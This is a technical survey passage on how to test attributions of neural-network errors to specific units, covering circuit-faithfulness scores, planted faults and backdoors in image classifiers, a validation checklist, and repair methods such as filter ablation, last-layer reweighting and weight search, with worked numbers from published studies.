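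The researchers swapped some parts of each known circuit for others, making many circuits of the same size. They considered a circuit better if it matched the intact model's answers more often on new prompts, with signals from outside the circuit taken from other prompts. They then counted how often the usual score ranked the worse circuit of a pair higher. In one of the ten models, the score with zero as the replacement value did so in 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the intact model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the ones it ranked lower.

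The proposed explanation is that replacing the outside signals changes the inputs of the parts that remain, so the score partly rewards circuits that happen to cope with the replacements. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected misjudgments, which supports this explanation. The comparison favours one replacement value, because "better" was defined with signals from other prompts. Scores that used the same kind of replacement were therefore bound to match that definition more often than scores that used zero. Even the scores favoured by this definition ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs when the circuits came from real search methods applied to ordinary language models.

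If an error persists when only 20 selected filters are active, that is not conclusive evidence that those filters cause it. Another 20 might reproduce the error better, and which set does best can depend on the values that replace the other filters' activations.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

A planted fault usually has a single cue that looks the same in every picture and almost always predicts the wrong class. Training can then concentrate the response in a few units, as in the backdoors that Liu and colleagues found by stimulating single neurons. The investigator also knows what to change to make a counterfactual picture. Natural errors often have none of these advantages. Two weak cues may have to act together, the cause may be something missing from the picture, or the label may be wrong and the classifier may not be at fault.

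Vu and colleagues applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of CheXNet's "pneumonia" predictions were correct. NeuCEPT grouped the images by neuron activations. In one group of 180 images, 91.3% of the predictions were correct, but in another group of 150, only 36.7% were. Heatmaps suggested that predictions in the second group relied on the edges of the image instead of the lungs. This narrows the search considerably, but because nobody planted the fault, there is no known list of responsible neurons to check the result against.

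Geng and colleagues ran the same test on four ordinary language-model tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out, so their results allow a rough comparison between built-in and natural mechanisms. For pairs of altered circuits, the comparison uses the median task's share of wrong preferences.

| Replacement for outside signals | Ten models with built-in circuits | Four tasks in ordinary models |
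|---|---|---|
| Signals from other prompts | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Average | 4.5% | 16.5% |
| Zero | 24.5% | 26.7% |

With the two gentler replacements, the score was wrong about three times as often on the natural circuits as on the built-in ones. With zero as the replacement, the error rates were nearly the same. This is only suggestive, because there were just four tasks, and the tasks and models differ in many other ways. It fits the expectation that a method's success on built-in mechanisms overstates how well it will do elsewhere.

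Planted faults aren't always easy to find, though. The neuron-stimulation test missed the backdoors of Qiu and colleagues. How hard a fault is to find depends on how the investigator plants it, so changing the method can make a test that uses planted faults more realistic.

For the bird classifier, one could train a series of networks in which the background matches the bird in 95%, 85% and 70% of the training pictures, and record the percentage at which the method stops finding the water units. If it fails at 85%, its failure to find a cause for a subtle natural error means very little. The series should also include a fault that requires two cues, a fault that depends on something missing, and a network with no planted fault, to show how often the method reports responsible units anyway. Liu and colleagues learned from their clean networks that antlers could set off their backdoor detector.

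### A checklist

Each of the following tests addresses a different way of being wrong, so passing one doesn't make up for failing another.

| Test | What passing it rules out |
|---|---|
| Add a shuffled change of the same size, several times | Any disturbance at that point would have corrected the error |
| Repeat the experiment with equally active random units from the same layers | The method found the right layers, or merely busy units |
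| Recompute the list on resampled pictures | The list depends on which pictures were collected |
| Look for unselected units with nearly the same activations | The selected unit is an arbitrary choice among near-duplicates |
| Predict the effect of ablations that were not used to compute the scores | The scores fit only noise in the original measurements |
| Run the method on a network without the fault | The method reports a culprit whether or not there is one |
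| Run it on planted faults of decreasing strength | The method can't find this kind of fault even when it is there |
| Change the selected units and classify new pictures, as Shah and colleagues did with a planted backdoor | The units only accompany the error, or matter only in the pictures used to find them |

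## Repairing the classifier as a test of the attribution

If certain units cause an error, changing them should correct it and leave most other predictions unchanged, so a repair can test an attribution. The investigator has to measure the targeted errors, similar errors on pictures not used in the repair, and accuracy on everything else.

Correcting the targeted error is easy on its own. The table compares two repairs of the bird classifier, one that sets the water unit u1 to zero and one that adds 1.6 to the "landbird" logit on every picture.

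| Repair | Margin, landbird over the lake | Margin, same bird in the forest | Margin, waterbird over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Zero u1 | +1.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Add 1.6 to "landbird" | +0.1 | +3.1 | −0.8 |

Both repairs correct the landbird over the lake, but the second creates a new error on the waterbird. It also leaves the classifier as dependent on the background as before. Moving the landbird from the lake to the forest still raises its margin by 3.0, compared with only 0.3 when u1 is set to zero.

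### Removing filters

Shah and colleagues repair classifiers purely by ablation. They take COAR's scores, which come from a regression on random ablations, for a few target pictures that the classifier gets wrong and a few reference pictures on which its behaviour should stay the same. For each filter they compute a t-statistic,

t = (mean target score − mean reference score) / √(target variance / number of targets + reference variance / number of references).

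A negative value means the filter lowers the correct class's margin more on the target pictures than on the reference ones. They then set the weights of the filters with the most negative values to zero.

The t-statistic is also a relative score. Suppose there is one target picture, so the target variance is zero, and 50 reference pictures on which two filters both average 0. Filter A scores −0.5 on the target, and its reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Filter B scores only −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The t-statistics are about −7 for A and −14 for B, so the method removes B first, although its estimated effect on the error is a fifth as large. This order makes sense for a repair because removing B disturbs other pictures less, but it doesn't show which filter contributed more to the mistake.

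In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and removing three of its 22,720 filters corrected the label. The pictures whose margins changed most, in either direction, also showed pen-like objects. Shah and colleagues repeated this for every error in the ImageNet validation set, making a separate edit each time, and corrected them all. The median drop in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 fewer correct predictions on 50,000 pictures. The edits are selective relative to the size of ImageNet, but few people would want to keep an edit that loses about 100 correct predictions to fix one error.

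An edit made for a single picture also can't show whether similar errors disappear. The edits for groups of pictures can.

| Fault | Filters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group in Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Worst group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% | 5% of test accuracy |
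| Planted backdoor in CIFAR-10 | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% | No more than 1% on pictures without the trigger |

For Waterbirds, the method needed only ten pictures of waterbirds over land and ten from the other groups. It also needed a labelled validation set, because Shah and colleagues chose how many filters to remove based on the accuracy of the worst-performing group in that set.

The backdoor gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Half of the airplane pictures in training had a blue square in the corner, so adding the square to other pictures made the network call them airplanes. The researchers chose which filters to remove using ten pictures with and without the square. Across test pictures, the correlation between the network's outputs with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92 after the repair. A general bias against "airplane" wouldn't have made the two outputs agree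 this closely, though it could also have raised accuracy, so the removed filters must have carried much of the square's influence.

They also repaired a version of CLIP that misclassified household objects when the picture contained a misleading word, such as "taxi". They chose the units using pictures with digitally added words, and the repair raised accuracy on such pictures from 51% to 89%. Accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels rose from 54% to 86%, so the repair also worked on a form of the error that they had not used to choose the units.

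### Reweighting the last layer

Ju and colleagues keep the suspected neurons but change how the last layer uses them. After listing candidates by the smallest change that corrects each mistake, and picking out the irrelevant-looking ones by eye, they retrain only the last layer, on the original training pictures. The loss has an extra term for each chosen neuron:

penalty = |p / p′ − o|,

where p is the probability of the class under investigation, p′ is its probability with the neuron's activation at zero, and o is a target that they usually set to 1.

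For the landbird over the lake, the probability of "waterbird" is 82% with u1 active and 18% with u1 at zero, a ratio of about 4.5. The ratio becomes 1 if u1 has the same weight to both classes, for example 0.75 to each. The unit would still respond to water, but like the any-bird unit u4, it would no longer favour either class. With many classes, shrinking a neuron's weight to one class doesn't guarantee this, because its weights to the others can still change the prediction.

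The repair was tested on known faults, using classifiers trained to recognize five animals. Every training picture of one animal contained the same object or setting, and the classifiers were then tested on pictures of that animal without this planted cue. A separate explanation method listed likely reasons for each mistake, and the last column shows how often the cue was among the top three.

| Class and planted cue | Accuracy before | Change with the ratio penalty | Change with plain shrinking | Mistakes blamed on the cue, before and after the ratio penalty |
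|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with chairs | 49.4% | +12.4 | −2.7 | 81.7%, 3.7% |
| Cats with books | 67.6% | +2.7 | −4.1 | 93.5%, 40.5% |
| Birds with sand | 58.5% | +19.3 | −6.5 | 94.4%, 89.3% |
| Dogs with water | 39.2% | +3.2 | +4.7 | 85.0%, 41.7% |
| Cats with keyboards | 54.5% | +23.3 | +7.7 | 38.3%, 8.0% |

The ratio penalty raised accuracy in all five cases and did better than plain shrinking in four. But accuracy didn't rise most where the cue's influence fell most. Accuracy on birds rose by 19 points, yet the explanation method still attributed 89% of the remaining mistakes to sand. For dogs with water, the share of mistakes attributed to the cue halved, but accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only the mistakes that remained after the repair, which may be the ones that depend most on the cue. Even so, the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how much of the planted fault the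 repair removed.

On Waterbirds, the repair raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 68.4% and lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 91.4%. Worst-group accuracy reached 72.4% when Ju and colleagues also chose, from the versions of the network saved during retraining, the one that did best on its weaker class. This selection added 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 from the neuron penalty. They don't report the effect of selection without the penalty, so the whole increase to 72.4% can't be treated as evidence about the neurons. A competing method, DISC, reached 83.6%, but it uses an outside collection of pictures that illustrate concepts.

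The gains of 19 points for COAR and 2.4 for NeuroInspect are not comparable measures of how well each method finds the responsible units, because the experiments used different networks, labels and repairs. Each team trained its own network, and average accuracy before repair was 87% for COAR and 92% for NeuroInspect. Shah and colleagues knew which group was failing and used that knowledge to choose which filters to remove and how many, whereas Ju and colleagues used no group labels. COAR's repair deletes filters throughout the network, while NeuroInspect's adjusts the weights of six neurons in the last layer. A fair comparison would give both methods the same network and labels, then apply the same kind of repair to the units each one selects.

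Ju and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy on the worst class in a collection of 102 kinds of flowers with no planted fault. One suspicious neuron responded to a watermark in pictures of sweet peas. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Those percentages match 4 and 7 correct pictures out of 12, so the improvement may be just three more correct pictures.

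### Solving for new weights

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) treats a repair as a set of inequalities. The method looks for a pattern of active and inactive neurons in one layer that correctly classified pictures of a class usually share. If a misclassified picture of that class breaks the pattern, the neurons that differ are suspected of causing the error. The method then selects the incoming weights that carry more signal on misclassified pictures than on correctly classified ones, and uses a constraint solver to find small changes that restore the pattern on the misclassified pictures and preserve it on the others.

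Their worked example is a network with two inputs. A misclassified input activates a neuron that is silent on correctly classified inputs of the same class. With a change of δ to one incoming weight, the neuron's sum on this input is

5.0 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 = 0.875 + 2.75δ.

The neuron switches off when the sum is zero or less, which requires δ to be about −0.32 or lower. The solver changes the weight from −1.5 to −1.9. This corrects the label without changing the labels of the other inputs in the example.

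NNrepair can also change the weights of the last layer, where the inequalities require the correct class to have the highest score. In either case, it solves for each class separately to produce one "expert" network per class, then combines the experts.

On a handwritten-digit classifier with a backdoor, repairing the last layer raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 10.4% to 55.9% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.1 points. Repairing the layer before it raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger by only 1.8 points. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the best gain was 3.8 points, and on ordinary errors no gain exceeded 0.2 points. Neither layer was consistently better to repair.

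The solver guarantees its inequalities only for the images it was given, so the repair may not carry over to others. The result also depended on how the experts were combined. With the same ten experts, accuracy on triggered digits was 55.9% when the most confident expert decided and 10.4%, the same as before the repair, when they voted. An investigator who tried only voting might have concluded that the weights were irrelevant to the fault. Usman and colleagues report accuracy under the best rule for each test set, which makes their results somewhat optimistic.

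### Searching for new weights

More recent methods usually search for new weights by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) examines eight methods that work on neurons and describes the typical procedure as finding the faulty neurons and then searching for better weights. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) apply this procedure to neurons that contribute to unequal error rates between groups of people.

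Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *RepTran*, ran one of the more careful tests on images. They collected 18 sets of errors made by vision transformers, such as all the pictures of one class that the network mistook for one other class. Their method favours neurons that are very active on the errors and whose activations vary differently on errors and correct predictions. It selects 472 weights attached to such neurons in the last block and searches for new values for them. The repair rate is the share of unseen errors of the same kind that the repair corrects. The break rate is the share of pictures the network classified correctly before the repair but misclassifies after it.

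| Weights changed | Average repair rate | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|
| 472 chosen by RepTran | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| 472 chosen at random | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| About 11 chosen by Arachne, an earlier method | 17.1% | 0.2% |

The choice of weights clearly matters, because the same search achieved little with random ones. A low break rate can still hide a lot of damage, though. For the most common confusion in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the repair corrected on average 20 of the 21 unseen errors and broke about 80 of the 9,118 pictures that had been right. (It may also have corrected errors outside the target set, which neither rate counts.)

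Repair rates ranged from 80% to 95% when all the errors in a set were confusions between the same two classes, but only from 14% to 69% when the network had wrongly assigned pictures of many classes to one class. The errors in those mixed sets probably have several causes. But a set whose pictures all have the same correct label is also easier to repair by making the network favour that label, as in the second bird repair. Checking which labels the broken pictures received would show how often this happened.

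Ishimoto and colleagues also modified Arachne to change as many weights as their own method does. When each changed 472 weights, the two methods were almost equal on a score that combines both rates (0.914 and 0.908 on CIFAR-100), but they mostly chose different weights. Across all settings, the median overlap (weights chosen by both methods divided by weights chosen by either) was 0.13. The two methods also corrected mostly the same pictures. In a comparison of three methods on 367 unseen errors, each of these two reliably corrected only five that neither of the others reliably corrected.

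So two largely different sets of weights in one layer can give nearly the same repair, and a successful repair can't show that either set is *the* faulty one. The two sets could overlap more in their neurons than in their weights, because each neuron in that block has more than 1,500 weights to choose from.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast. The researchers ranked neurons by approximate Shapley values, then searched for new weights for either the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked or a random set. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, repairing the highest-ranked neurons cut the trigger's success rate by 99.1%, from 97% to about 1%. Repairing random neurons cut it by 0.5%, and repairing the lowest-ranked cut it by 0.05%.

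This is good evidence that the ranking finds useful places to intervene, but the conditions were favourable because the method ranked neurons by comparing the backdoored network with a clean copy. Someone investigating a natural error rarely has a copy of the network without the error. The difference between repairing the highest-ranked neurons and repairing random ones was also smaller for a classifier of census records that treated racial groups unequally. Repairing the highest-ranked neurons reduced the unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for random neurons.

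A fault can also spread beyond the part of the network that a repair targets. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether an AI model could work directly from the weights of a small classifier of 12 animal breeds to repair damage caused by training with wrong breed names. The AI model had an exact description of the faulty training. It mainly removed a uniform shift from each row of weights, and this shift accounts for most of the early damage. After half a round of faulty training, 5 of 10 repairs brought the network within 8 percentage points of the healthy one. After eight rounds, when the damage had spread into the hidden units, only 1 of 10 did.

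### Repairing somewhere else

Changing a unit that had no part in the error can also repair the classifier. The ripple unit, for example, is active over water but has zero weight to both classes. If its activation always equals u1's, giving it a weight of 1.5 to "landbird" exactly cancels u1's contribution. The landbird over the lake then gets a margin of +1.5, and every other picture gets the same margin as if we had set u1 to zero. All three measurements would be identical for the two repairs, even though the ripple unit did not influence any label before we changed its weight.

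In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how often locating a fact in a language model fails to show where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. To locate a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, they added noise to the name of the subject, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights in one layer to make the model give a different answer, and repeated this for nine layers.

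If edits worked best where a fact is stored, editing success should have been positively correlated with the layer's restoring effect. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

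Part of that result could be a ceiling effect. The main editing method succeeded almost completely in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including raising the probability of the correct answer, which is closest to repairing an error. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

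They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model stores in others. They don't conclude that the tracing was wrong, since where a network carries information is a different question from where one can best change its output. Their experiments cover whole layers and short factual sentences in two language models, so the gap could be larger or smaller for single filters in an image classifier.

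Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how a standard control can miss this problem. In a language model with 1,024 attention heads, they selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple correction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of correction to 16 random heads had much less effect. This looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

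They then trained the best correction they could find for each set of heads, and the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. Both came close to the result of adjusting all the heads. Adjusting a single head was sometimes enough. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, 5 matched the full adjustment, and none of those 5 had been good at distinguishing true from false answers. The first comparison had therefore shown only that the simple correction worked better on the selected heads than on random ones.

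Location still mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads did not do as well. Wang and Veitch had also selected the original 16 by correlation, so units chosen by ablation might do better against random ones. But the result changes how to interpret the random controls in the image studies. When new weights for random neurons fail to repair an error, the neurons may be the wrong ones, or the search may have been too weak to find the right weights.

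### What a successful repair establishes

The conclusion a successful repair supports depends on the kind of repair. Shah and colleagues only removed filters, which can't add a cancelling signal like the ripple unit's. If removing a group of filters corrects an error, the group's signal was necessary for that error when the rest of the network is held fixed and the group's outputs are replaced with zero. Some of the 210 filters removed in the Waterbirds repair may still have contributed nothing to the errors. One could find them by restoring filters one at a time and checking whether the errors return.

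Removing a unit can also make up for a problem elsewhere. For example, removing the water unit can correct the label of a landbird half hidden by a branch.

A repair that uses new weights is weaker evidence that the units caused the errors, because the new weights can introduce a signal that the original network never used. If the repair works, it shows that changing those units can control the error. If it also works on unseen pictures, the errors have enough in common for one change to correct them. To argue that the units caused the original errors, an investigator has to ablate them or swap their activations in the unrepaired network. The ripple unit would fail that test, since zeroing it changes nothing.

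The repaired network should also go through the original counterfactual test, because correct labels alone don't show that it depends less on the background.

A failed repair is weaker evidence about the attribution than a successful one. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, an older method called CARE cut the success of backdoors by about 98% in one network and by less than 2% in a larger one. In the larger network, CARE may have selected the wrong neurons, or it may have selected the right ones and failed to find weights that worked. Running CARE's weight search on neurons that another method had repaired successfully would help distinguish these explanations.
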